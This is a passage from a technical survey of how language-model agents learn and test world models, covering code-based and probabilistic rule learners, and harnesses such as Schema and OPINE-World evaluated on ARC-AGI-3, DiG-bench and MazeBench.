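Requiring a program didn't reliably help, and it lowered both scores with GPT-5.5. The version with the history check always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the description alone. Its advantage may come from the templates and fixed code structure it also received, rather than from the check. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

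With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the first and the last version completed all 183 levels, scoring 96.0 and 98.8 respectively. The games were public before the model's release, so some of them may have been in its training data. Still, a strong agent can evidently solve these games without maintaining a program or systematically checking it.

### Correcting a language model with a few rules

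Another option is to let the language model keep making the predictions, and add code rules only where it goes wrong. *WALL-E* (2024) introduced this design, on the grounds that a language model already knows most of how a typical environment works. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, developed it further. Their system works as follows:

1. The language model predicts whether each action will succeed or fail, and the system compares this with what happens.
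2. The language model reads recent transitions and proposes rules in English, such as "making something fails if there is no table nearby". It also records what each item requires and where it has seen things.
3. It translates this knowledge into Python functions that return success or failure and suggest what to do instead.
4. The system keeps the function that corrects the most wrong predictions, then the one that corrects the most of those left, and so on.

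If a rule disagrees with the language model's prediction, the rule wins. The agent then reads the suggestion and proposes another action.

The selection in the last step, as Zhou and colleagues write it, counts the errors a rule corrects but not the ones it introduces. Suppose the language model predicts success 100 times and is wrong 10 times. The rule "every action fails" would correct all 10 errors, so the system would choose it first, even though it would make the other 90 predictions wrong. Zhou and colleagues prompt for rules that fit all the transitions, but checking the combined model against the history would be safer.

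Predicting only success or failure also omits an action's other effects. When the agent on our grid steps onto a fire, the step succeeds because the agent ends up in the cell, but the agent also loses 10 health. A success-or-failure rule can't express that loss.

Zhou and colleagues tested WALL-E 2.0 in Mars, a game like Minecraft whose designers changed some of the rules to contradict common sense. In one version, cows shoot arrows. WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.5 for the best earlier language-model agent. DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model, reached 7.9, but it took a million steps, while WALL-E 2.0 took 5,600. When the terrain, the survival rules and the crafting rules were all changed together, WALL-E 2.0 earned only 1.3.

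Most of the improvement came from the rules. The agent scored 3.6 without a world model, 3.8 when a language model made the predictions without rules, and 6.7 with just six rules that the system had selected. When the system skipped selection and kept every rule, the score fell to 1.5, which is worse than having no world model.

### Code compared with logic

Python is clearly more expressive than metarules. A program can easily calculate a gin rummy score or trace a beam of light until it hits a wall, whereas a metarule learner would need suitable templates and many invented predicates. But this expressiveness makes it impossible to keep track of every program that fits the log, as Aineto and Scala do for simple preconditions. A program that passes the history check also lacks SAM's guarantee that plans made with it will work.

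Rules written in logic are usually easier to repair than rules written in Python. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' system can identify the rule behind a false prediction and delete it without a language model. In Python, the effect of a line can depend on the lines before it, as the misplaced coin rule showed, so finding a fault requires reading the code. Courtis and colleagues found that clearly structured code was more efficient to repair, and Dainese and colleagues suggest dividing a model into small functions that a language model can rewrite separately.

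A language model also brings knowledge that a logic learner would need as background facts. For example, it can write a rule about lava before the agent has touched any, which a logic learner can't do because `lava` is just a symbol to it. This prior knowledge can lead to wrong rules in a game like Mars, where familiar things behave in unfamiliar ways.

A language model can also write that knowledge as logical rules instead of Python. Hu and colleagues tested this on 103 descriptions of planning problems, using PDDL, the standard language for rules in the style of *STRIPS*. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rules in one attempt, 45.5% of the results were valid PDDL, compared with 93.1% with Agent2World's tests and revisions. The preconditions remained the weakest part, scoring 64 out of 100 for agreement with the reference answers, compared with 87 for the choice of predicates.

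Having a language model write and revise code is expensive, but the agent may need to do it only once. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens on Sokoban, which cost about $15 at the time, and could then act without calling the language model again. Dainese and colleagues found that the finished code ran 10,000 to a million times faster than asking a language model for each prediction. The initial cost is harder to justify if the agent will use the model only briefly or if the rules keep changing. Courtis and colleagues reduced this cost by having the language model draft the rules in English before writing the code.

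## Learning rules for chance events

The goblin in the six-step log hits at step 5 but not at step 6. A learner that requires exact predictions has to delete the rule "goblins hit" or add an exception for coins. If goblins sometimes miss by chance, the learner instead needs rules that give each outcome a probability, and a scoring method that doesn't reject a rule after one miss.

### Scoring a rule by its likelihood

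The usual score is based on the *likelihood*, the probability that a rule assigns to the results in the log. Learners normally use its logarithm, so that they can add the log-probabilities of the steps instead of multiplying their probabilities. The rule "goblins always hit" assigns step 6 a probability of zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity, however many other steps it predicts correctly.

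If goblins hit with probability $p$, the likelihood of the two steps is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. But it is 0.16 at $p = 0.2$, so two steps are far too few to estimate how often goblins hit. The rule with the coin exception still fits best, with a likelihood of 1.

To discourage such exceptions, learners subtract a penalty for complexity. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, score a set of rules $R$ by

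$$S(R) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a,r_{(s,a)}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{r \in R} \text{PEN}(r)$$

The first sum runs over the recorded transitions, and $r_{(s,a)}$ is the rule that applies to each one. $\text{PEN}(r)$ is the number of literals in rule $r$, and the paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. The table applies this score to steps 5 and 6, counting one literal for each condition and each effect.

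| Rule | Literals | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins always hit | 2 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Goblins hit half the time | 2 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Goblins always hit unless there is a coin | 3 | 0 | −1.50 |

The coin rule still scores higher. The chance rule would overtake it only with a penalty of more than 1.39 per literal, which would also make the learner slower to accept real exceptions. More data is a better remedy. If a goblin hits the agent on a coin at a seventh step, the coin rule's score falls to minus infinity, while the chance rule, now with $p = 2/3$, scores −2.91. If coins do protect the agent, each further encounter lowers the chance rule's score by about 0.69 and leaves the coin rule's score unchanged.

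### Noisy deictic rules

Pasula and colleagues developed their rules for a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics. Piles of blocks sometimes fall over, and the robot's gripper works only on medium-sized blocks, and not reliably even on those. Here is one of their example rules in words:

```
pickup(X), where Y is the block under X
if the hand is empty and Y's height is below 10:
    0.7   X is in the hand and no longer on Y, and Y is clear
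    0.1   no change
    0.2   noise
```

Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together, so the robot never ends up with the block both in its hand and still on the pile.

The action names only X, and the rule finds Y by its relation to X. This is a *deictic reference*, which identifies an object relative to the agent or the action, as "the one under it" does in speech. Older rules had to name both blocks, as in pickup(X, Y), so a planner had to consider every pair and reject most of them. With 20 blocks, there are 380 ordered pairs but only 20 single blocks. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), which uses rules with deictic references, reports that they reduce the number of possible actions by a factor of ten or more.

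A rule applies only if each of its deictic references picks out exactly one object, so a rule about "the goblin next to the agent" wouldn't apply if two goblins were next to the agent. The learner could handle that case by defining a new concept that counts the goblins nearby. It can already define a block's height as the number of things below it, for example. It can also define "in the hand" as a block that isn't on anything.

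The *noise outcome* covers everything the rule doesn't describe. A falling tower can land in a huge number of ways, and a rule that listed them all would be useless. The rule gives only their total probability, and the score assigns a small fixed probability, $p_{min}$, to any particular state reached through noise. Suppose the noise outcome has probability 0.2 and $p_{min}$ is 0.001. An unexplained result then has a probability of 0.0002 and a logarithm of −8.5. If the learner described the result as a separate outcome with probability 0.1, the logarithm would be −2.3. The improvement of 6.2 would pay for 12 extra literals, so the learner has good reason to describe anything it can describe briefly. A *default rule* covers actions to which no other rule applies, and predicts either no change or noise. (Noise can also absorb the first few signs of a rare but regular effect.)

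Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so Pasula and colleagues use three nested greedy searches, which may miss the best set:

1. The outer search adds rules to the set or alters existing ones.
2. For each proposed rule, the middle search chooses a list of outcomes.
3. The inner search finds the probabilities of those outcomes that make the log most likely.

If every recorded result matches only one outcome, the inner search can use frequencies. A goblin that hit in 30 of 50 encounters gets a hit probability of 0.6. The calculation is harder when outcomes overlap. For example, painting a block might leave it painted and wet 80% of the time and otherwise do nothing. If the block was already painted and wet, both outcomes lead to the same state, so that step doesn't help the learner estimate the 80%.

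At most one rule may apply to each step, so that rule must list every combination of chance events. If three goblins each move left or right at random, the rule must list eight outcomes, and with ten goblins it must list 1,024.

### PoE-World: many small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids these long lists by splitting the model into hundreds of small programs, each about one aspect of the world. One program might make the player die on touching a skull, and another might set the player's speed when the action is "left". The model is a *product of experts*, which raises each program's probability to the power of a learned weight and multiplies the results.

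GPT-4o reads a short stretch of the log and suggests causes in English, then turns each one into Python. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found it much more effective to ask for simple deterministic programs than for probabilistic ones. The system then makes each program probabilistic by putting most of the probability on the value the program sets and a little on every other value, so one wrong prediction can't reduce the whole product to zero. If a program doesn't set a value, all values get equal probability. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the log most likely, and the system deletes programs with a weight below 0.01, so bad suggestions from the language model do little lasting harm.

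The method was tested on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The agent learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames per game and then from at most 3,000 steps of its own. The demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge included no rewards.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's program with the same planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | 100 |
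| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the difference in points in a game to 21, so PoE-World's agent still lost heavily, though by less than the other agents that had little data. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means that the agent collected a key, which PPO never did. PoE-World's agent collected the key in only 5 of 9 tries. Its score is still a perfect 100, apparently because the planner had three attempts with each learned model.

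WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines of code and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and correctly restricted the player to platforms and ladders. However, PoE-World's model predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of randomly chosen frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's.

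PoE-World also learns *hard constraints* that rule out impossible scenes. For instance, the feet of a player on a conveyor belt must be level with the top of the belt. Without these constraints, accuracy was almost the same, at 30%, but the agent got the key in only 2 of 9 tries. Nine tries is a small sample, but an impossible scene would probably harm a planner more than a slightly wrong one.

The method relies on a tool that extracts a list of objects from each frame. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair this tool by hand for both games, which is why they didn't test more games.

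### OneLife: weighting only the laws that apply

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, also multiply small programs, but in their system, OneLife, each program makes predictions only where it is relevant. Each program is a *law* with a precondition and an effect. A law is active when its precondition holds, and its effect gives probabilities for a few attributes, such as a zombie's position. The probability that attribute $o$ takes the value $v$ is

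$$p(o = v \mid s, a) \;\propto \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{active laws for } o} \phi_i(o = v \mid s,a)^{\theta_i}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability given by law $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The symbol $\propto$ means that we divide by the total afterwards so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two laws about goblins are active. Law A gives a hit a probability of 0.9 and a miss 0.1, and has weight 1. Law B gives a hit a probability of 0.3 and a miss 0.7, and has weight 0.5.

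$$\text{hit: } 0.9^1 \times 0.3^{0.5} \approx 0.493 \qquad \text{miss: } 0.1^1 \times 0.7^{0.5} \approx 0.084$$

The combined chance of a hit is $0.493 / (0.493 + 0.084)$, or about 0.85. If B's weight were zero, B would have no effect and the chance would be 0.9. Multiplying the laws' predictions can also make a model overconfident. Two copies of law A, each with weight 1, would raise the chance of a hit to 0.99, although the second copy adds no information. Fitting the weights to the log corrects this overconfidence.

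To fit them, the learner works out how a small change in each weight would affect the log-likelihood. If the observed value is $v^*$, the slope for law $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(v^*)}{\partial \theta_i} = \log \phi_i(v^*) - \sum_v p(v) \log \phi_i(v)$$

If the goblin misses, the slope is about −1.9 for A and +0.7 for B, which pushes A's weight down and B's up. A hit has the opposite effect, with slopes of about +0.3 and −0.1. A law about crafting a pickaxe isn't active at this step, so it isn't in the product and its slope is zero. Neither A nor B would change at step 2 of our log, where no goblin is nearby.

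Khan and colleagues argue that this improves on PoE-World because irrelevant programs there add noise by giving every value equal probability. This explanation is doubtful, since such programs multiply every value's probability by the same number, which makes no difference once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The advantage may have more to do with how the two systems fit their weights.

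### Crafter-OO and its two tests

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on Crafter-OO, a version they built of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. Crafter-OO stores the whole game state as one structured text record of objects and their attributes. The next state depends only on this record and the action, and researchers can edit the record to set up any situation.

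OneLife learns from a single episode, without rewards or goals. A language model explores the game, with instructions to discover as many of the mechanics as it can. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions, but often fails to learn what the more advanced tools require. Ordinary code then lists which parts of the state changed at each step, and a language model writes laws to explain each change.

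The evaluation uses short scripted scenarios, such as trying to mine stone with and without a pickaxe. It has two kinds of measure:

- **State ranking:** the model has to pick out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The others break the game's rules, for instance by giving the player the wrong tool. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the true state always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.
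- **State fidelity:** the model predicts a next state, and the score is the number of edits needed to turn it into the true one.

| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
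| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife had a better mean reciprocal rank than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it needed slightly more edits than the same laws without learned weights. Even the best model ranked a rule-breaking state above the true one more than 80% of the time, so these models are still far from reliable. WorldCoder did worse than chance, probably because a deterministic program gives no probability to anything except the exact state it predicts.

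For the PoE-World row, Khan and colleagues gave PoE-World OneLife's exploration and laws, because its own way of writing programs was specific to Atari. The comparison therefore tests only how the weights are fitted, which OneLife does better.

### What independence leaves out

PoE-World and OneLife both assume *conditional independence*, which means that, given the current state and action, each attribute of the next state varies independently of the others. This keeps the calculation manageable because the model never has to list combinations of attribute values, but it also means the model can't represent connections between changes that happen together.

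Suppose a goblin hits half the time and always steals a coin when it hits. A model that treats attributes as independent learns that the agent loses health half the time and a coin half the time. It then predicts a 25% chance of losing only health and a 25% chance of losing only a coin, though neither ever happens. A rule in the style of Pasula and colleagues avoids this error by listing the loss of health and the loss of the coin as one outcome.

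One of OneLife's laws has this weakness. It allows a skeleton's horizontal and vertical positions each to change by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible cells. If skeletons can move only along a row or a column, the four diagonal cells are impossible, yet the law gives them 44% of the probability. PoE-World's hard constraints can repair some errors of this kind because they apply to several attributes of the next scene together. They can't catch the error in the stolen coin example, because a scene with fewer coins and full health looks normal.

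### Hidden causes that look like chance

The goblin at step 6 may have failed to hit because it was asleep, not because its attack missed. Suppose half of all goblins are asleep and the rest always hit. The rule "goblins hit half the time" then gives the right probability for any single encounter, but the wrong probabilities for several encounters in a row with the same goblin.

Suppose the agent has 40 health and plans to spend five steps next to one goblin. Under the chance rule, it dies if at least four of the five attacks hit, which has a 19% chance of happening. In reality, it dies whenever the goblin is awake, which is 50% of the time. The average number of hits is 2.5 in both cases, so checking the average damage wouldn't reveal the error, but checking the order of hits and misses would. If the misses were pure chance, a miss would be equally likely after a hit or a miss, whereas a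 sleeping goblin misses every time.

Pasula and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state, which they call "ultimately indefensible". PoE-World lets each program use the whole history of observations and actions, so a program could predict that a goblin that has just missed will miss again. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this over explicit hidden variables to keep the programs separate. A hidden variable for how long the player has been falling, for example, would change the input of every program, including those unrelated to falling.

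Whether an event counts as chance also depends on how much detail the model includes. Crafter-OO's state contains the internal state of its random-number generator, so in principle every zombie's next move is predictable. But to predict these moves, a learner would have to reproduce the exact order in which the game updates its zombies, and Khan and colleagues reasonably prefer a law that zombies tend to chase a nearby player.

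*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POMDP Coder, a method that learns models with explicit hidden variables. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. POMDP Coder has a language model write four short probabilistic programs, which describe how episodes start, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left once, the agent should be 85% sure it is there, and after hearing it there twice, 97% sure. A planner can use these beliefs to decide when to open a door.

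POMDP Coder starts from ten demonstrations and revises its programs after each new episode. It matched or beat every alternative, including a language model that chose each action directly, in the tiger problem, another classic problem and five MiniGrid tasks. Curtis and colleagues also had a robot search for an apple. The apple was always on a cabinet in the demonstrations, so the robot learned to expect it on cabinets and searched more efficiently than one that assumed it could be anywhere.

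The method scores a program by its *coverage*, the share of recorded transitions to which it gives a nonzero probability. This is a much weaker test than likelihood. On steps 5 and 6, a program in which goblins hit 1% of the time has the same perfect coverage as one in which they hit half the time, although the first program's likelihood is 25 times lower. Curtis and colleagues tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and gave the language model feedback that was harder to understand. They acknowledge that coverage rewards programs that spread their probability too widely.

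The method also gets a lot of help with hidden states. People define the format of the state in advance, so the tiger's location is already a named variable, and the learner sees the true hidden states after each episode. To use the method on our grid, someone would have to include "asleep" in the description of a goblin and tell the agent after each episode which goblins had been asleep.

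## Acting to test the model, and planning with it

A learner that only reads a log can compare only the cases the log contains. Everything hot in the six-step log is also red, so a thousand more steps onto fire and lava would leave the hot rule and the red rule tied. If there is a red flower in the next cell, an agent that chooses its own actions can break the tie in one step by moving onto it, because the red rule predicts a loss of 10 health and the hot rule predicts none.

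Deliberate tests also deal with some confounders. An agent that cautiously carries a shield through every fire never observes what fire does to it without the shield. It can find out by putting the shield down and stepping into a fire.

### What a test is worth

*Expected information gain* measures how much an action is likely to reduce the learner's uncertainty about which rule is true. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this way of valuing experiments in 1956. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$, where $p(h)$ is the probability of rule $h$. Two equally likely rules have an entropy of 1 bit, and a rule known for certain has an entropy of 0. The expected gain from action $a$ is

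$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(\text{now}) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, H(\text{after seeing } o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. Here is the calculation for four possible steps, if the agent considers the two rules equally likely.

| Next step | Hot rule predicts | Red rule predicts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava again | −10 | −10 | 0 bits |
| Grey pebble | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Red flower | 0 | −10 | 1 bit |
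| White-hot iron plate | −10 | 0 | 1 bit |

The flower and the plate are equally informative but may not be equally safe. If the agent is 90% sure of the hot rule, either test has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, but the agent loses an average of 1 health testing the flower and 9 testing the plate. The formula doesn't include health loss, so the agent has to weigh it separately.

One test may not be enough. If the hot-and-red rule is a third equally likely candidate, the entropy starts at 1.58 bits, and testing the flower is expected to remove 0.92 bits. A harmless flower eliminates the red rule but leaves the other two, which can only be separated by testing an object like the plate. Tests are also less informative when outcomes are random. If hazards hurt only 80% of the time, testing the flower in the two-rule case is expected to remove 0.61 bits, and after one harmless step the red rule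 still has a probability of 1 in 6.

The bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only rules the learner has thought of. If the real cause is a smell of sulphur, the flower test will make the agent certain of the hot rule, which is wrong. A learner that writes Python also can't list every program that fits its log, so it can't compute the gain exactly. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld et al., 2024) had a language model propose a limited set of rules and chose experiments using this kind of calculation. Most of the systems below use rougher methods. WorldCoder's optimism requirement, for example, produces tests only as a by-product of plans that fail to earn the predicted reward.

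### Language models as experimenters

Language-model agents often don't look for tests like the flower. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with hidden rules, includes an analysis of 47 runs that Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed. In 38 of them, the agent settled early on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 13, it kept repeating an invalid action despite explicit feedback.

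Agents can also see decisive evidence and not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the documentation stated that one command would give the agent a full solution. Agents saw this statement in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so the experiment probably overstates how often they would ignore a surprising fact about how the world works.

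Training for success can make exploration worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in environments unlike those in their original training data. The success rate of a single attempt (Pass@1) rose slightly, but the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds (Pass@k) fell markedly, a pattern they call *exploration collapse*. For example, an agent that solves each of ten tasks 20% of the time has a Pass@1 of 20% and a Pass@8 of 83%. If training makes it solve three tasks every time and the other seven never, both figures become 30%. Their remedy, SPA, trains the model to predict the environment before training it to succeed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SPA raised the success rate in Sokoban from 25.6% to 59.8%.

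### Schema's loop

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a *harness*, which is the software around a language model that supplies its observations and tools and carries out its actions. Schema leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The agent writes a program $P$ with the form

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ the predicted next observation. The program's internal state, $z_t$, holds what the screen doesn't show, such as whether the player has already used a switch. The loop has four steps:

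1. The agent writes or revises the program, including the code that finds objects on the screen.
2. The harness runs the history check and shows the agent each wrong prediction next to the real result.
3. The agent picks a target and a search method, and the harness searches inside the program for actions that reach the target. This uses no real actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the agent.

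In one game, the player carries a key-shaped symbol past an object that changes the symbol's colour. The program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The history check then showed that the program predicted 138 of 139 transitions correctly. After the agent added the missing rule, the program predicted all 139 correctly, and a search through 795 distinct states found a 15-step route to the end of the level.

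The target in step 3 can be the goal of the game, or a situation in which the agent could test a doubtful rule, such as standing next to the red flower. Schema doesn't compute information gain, but lets the language model decide what is worth testing.

The history check in step 2 starts each prediction from the recorded observation, not from the program's own previous prediction. A small error that would grow over a 30-step plan may therefore go unnoticed until the agent acts, which is one reason to keep checking during step 4. This checking takes little compute because the harness calls the language model again only when a prediction is wrong.

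### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, plus two sets of 55 hidden games. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The score is *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE), which counts actions in the environment but not the computation between them. For a game with $L$ levels of which the agent completes the first $k$, it is

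$$\text{RHAE} = \frac{1}{W}\,\min\Big(1 + 2 + \dots + k,\ \ e_1 + 2e_2 + \dots + k e_k\Big), \qquad e_i = \min\big(1.15,\ (h_i/a_i)^2\big)$$

where $W = 1 + 2 + \dots + L$, so later levels count for more. The efficiency $e_i$ compares $a_i$, the number of actions the agent took on level $i$, with $h_i$, the median among people who completed that level on first meeting the game. An agent that completes four of six levels at human speed scores 10/21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on each level, it scores only 12%, because the penalty is quadratic. Speed beyond the human median can make up for a slow level elsewhere, but can't raise the score above the weighted share of levels completed.

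Zeng and colleagues tested the same models with Schema and with two ordinary coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which let an agent keep notes and run code. The table shows average scores on the public games.

| Model | Ordinary coding tools | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
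| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

Without tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Fable 5 in Schema completed all 183 levels with 57% of the actions people needed.

### Removing one part at a time

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten public games in which people needed the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

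| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Without the history check | 62.3% |
| Without search | 59.2% |
| Prose notes in place of the program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during action | 52.4% |

Removing the checks during action hurt performance the most. In one level, the player has a limited energy supply and can refill it at yellow stations, each of which works once. The program treated the stations as reusable, so the agent made a 43-action plan that relied on returning to a used one. The first action exposed the mistake, because the station vanished when the player left it. Schema would have stopped there, but the version without checks carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of that version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan.

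The history check matters when a repair breaks an older rule. In a game with mirrors, a target hid the selection marker on the third level, so the version without this check changed how its program identifies the selected piece. The revised program correctly predicted only 1 of the 16 recorded steps on the first level, while the old one had predicted all 16. A conflict like this can also show that the program is missing a distinction, and a system called Alice uses such conflicts to decide what to explore.

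A program that passes every history check doesn't produce efficient plans by itself. Schema without search entered one level with a program that had passed all 252 checks, but the agent had to work out the route itself and took 233 actions. With search, Schema took 65. The player had to meet a moving marker at the right moment, and the search found that stepping down and then up would bring them together.

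The sizes of these differences are uncertain. In the main experiment, the full system with Opus 4.8 averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, about 12 points more than in this test. The limit of 2,000 actions doesn't explain the gap, because every level that counted in the main run was complete before action 1,000. If two runs of the same system can differ by 12 points, the 10.6-point drop from removing the history check could be mostly luck. The 20.5-point drop from removing the checks during action is more convincing.

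Something in Schema besides the program may also contribute to its lead over ordinary coding tools. With prose notes in place of the program, Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% on these ten games, compared with 45.4% in Claude Code on all 25. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### DiG-bench and a rule about strings

DiG-bench consists of text games in which the agent must discover the rules and the winning condition with few lives and a limited number of steps. In one game, a hidden rule accepts some strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The agent can query strings freely, then must classify eight new ones, losing a life for each mistake. On the third level, Schema with GPT-6 Astra first found that "a" was accepted, then considered three rules in turn.

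| Rule at the time | New queries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: all rejected | ba contradicts the rule |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: all accepted | ac contradicts the rule |
| More a's than b's | baa accepted, abba rejected, cad accepted | All as predicted |

The agent then classified all eight strings correctly. The query "baa" was a good test because it had more a's than b's but didn't start with "a".

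These twelve queries still didn't rule out another rule, "contains an a, and the numbers of a's and b's differ". That rule would have misclassified two of the eight quiz strings, each of which had one a and two b's. Querying "abb" would have distinguished the two rules without penalty. The agent chose the right rule, probably because it preferred the simpler one. If it had chosen the other, the history check alone couldn't have detected the error.

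In its best run, Schema won all 21 public games. The averages over three runs, in games won out of 21, are slightly lower.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra in Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema helped most when the model did less reasoning. At medium reasoning effort, it reduced the lives lost in the main run from 96 to 34. Nearly all its remaining failures were in the hardest of the seven difficulty tiers, where it won 17 of 27 attempts, compared with 5 for the model alone.

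### MazeBench and the ice rule

MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems, with lifts, bridges, springs and other mechanisms whose rules the player must discover. In a 36-hour run of 27,819 actions, Schema with GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The median among the top 50 human players was 29 gems and 137 rooms, though the best of them collected 80 gems. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems and the same model in Codex had 23. These were single runs, so the comparison with Codex is only suggestive.

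The run also shows the agent reusing a rule long after learning it. At action 2,629, the player slid across two tiles of ice and stopped at a wall. The agent added a sliding rule to its program and tested other directions, and the program predicted all nine tests correctly. Almost 25,000 actions later, the agent met a new ice maze in a different room. By then, the system had condensed the language model's conversation at least 35 times to fit its memory limit, so the model might well have lost the rule if it had been recorded only in the conversation. The agent added the new room's layout to the program without changing any of its 58 existing functions and classes. Search then found a 38-action route to a gem, and every step went as predicted.

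Schema's program also stayed shorter than prose notes. After about 20,000 actions, it had 2,012 lines, while a version of Schema that kept notes instead had 6,133.

### OPINE-World and where to look next

Schema relies on the language model to notice what it hasn't tested. OPINE-World, by Courtis and colleagues, keeps count. For each type of object and each action, it records how often every effect occurred. If the agent has tried a combination $n$ times and the most common effect occurred $s$ times, the system draws a number from the distribution

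$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$$

and uses one minus that number as the priority for trying the combination again. The average priority is 0.5 for a combination the agent has never tried, 0.42 for one with the same effect in 6 of 10 tries, and 0.08 for one with the same effect in all 10. The agent therefore tends to return to actions with few or inconsistent results. Once the learner has found a property that explains a mixture of results, such as a wall in the player's way, a further calculation shows that they no longer need investigating.

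Unlike expected information gain, this priority doesn't require a list of rival rules, so it could lead the agent to try the red flower before the agent has considered colour. However, it gives an untouched grey pebble the same priority, even though stepping on the pebble wouldn't distinguish the hot rule from the red rule. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that some of this exploration targets uncertainties irrelevant to the goal, and that the agent often can't know this in advance.

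The December 2026 version of the paper reports that OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. The lower scores appear to come from hidden games and the higher ones from the public games. This difference probably matters little for Opus 4.8, since models without tools also score very low on the public games. A better comparison is the 63.7% scored by the best other system that Courtis and colleagues tested with GPT-5.5.

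Without the effect counts, the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. Courtis and colleagues attribute this to weaker evidence rather than worse modelling. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, both wrote rules for nearly all the effects they saw, but the full system saw 920 distinct effects and the reduced one only 449. This difference may be partly a result of success, because the full system also completed 60 levels to the other's 27, and later levels introduce new effects. The share of repeated action sequences, 6.0% with the counts and 14.4% without them, is better evidence for their explanation. In one game, the reduced version repeated about a third of its sequences and never completed a level.

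OPINE-World also keeps notes in English beside its program for guesses that it can't yet turn into code. On five games, removing these notes lowered the score and increased the actions and tokens used per level. This is compatible with Schema's result, which came from replacing a program with prose rather than adding prose to it.

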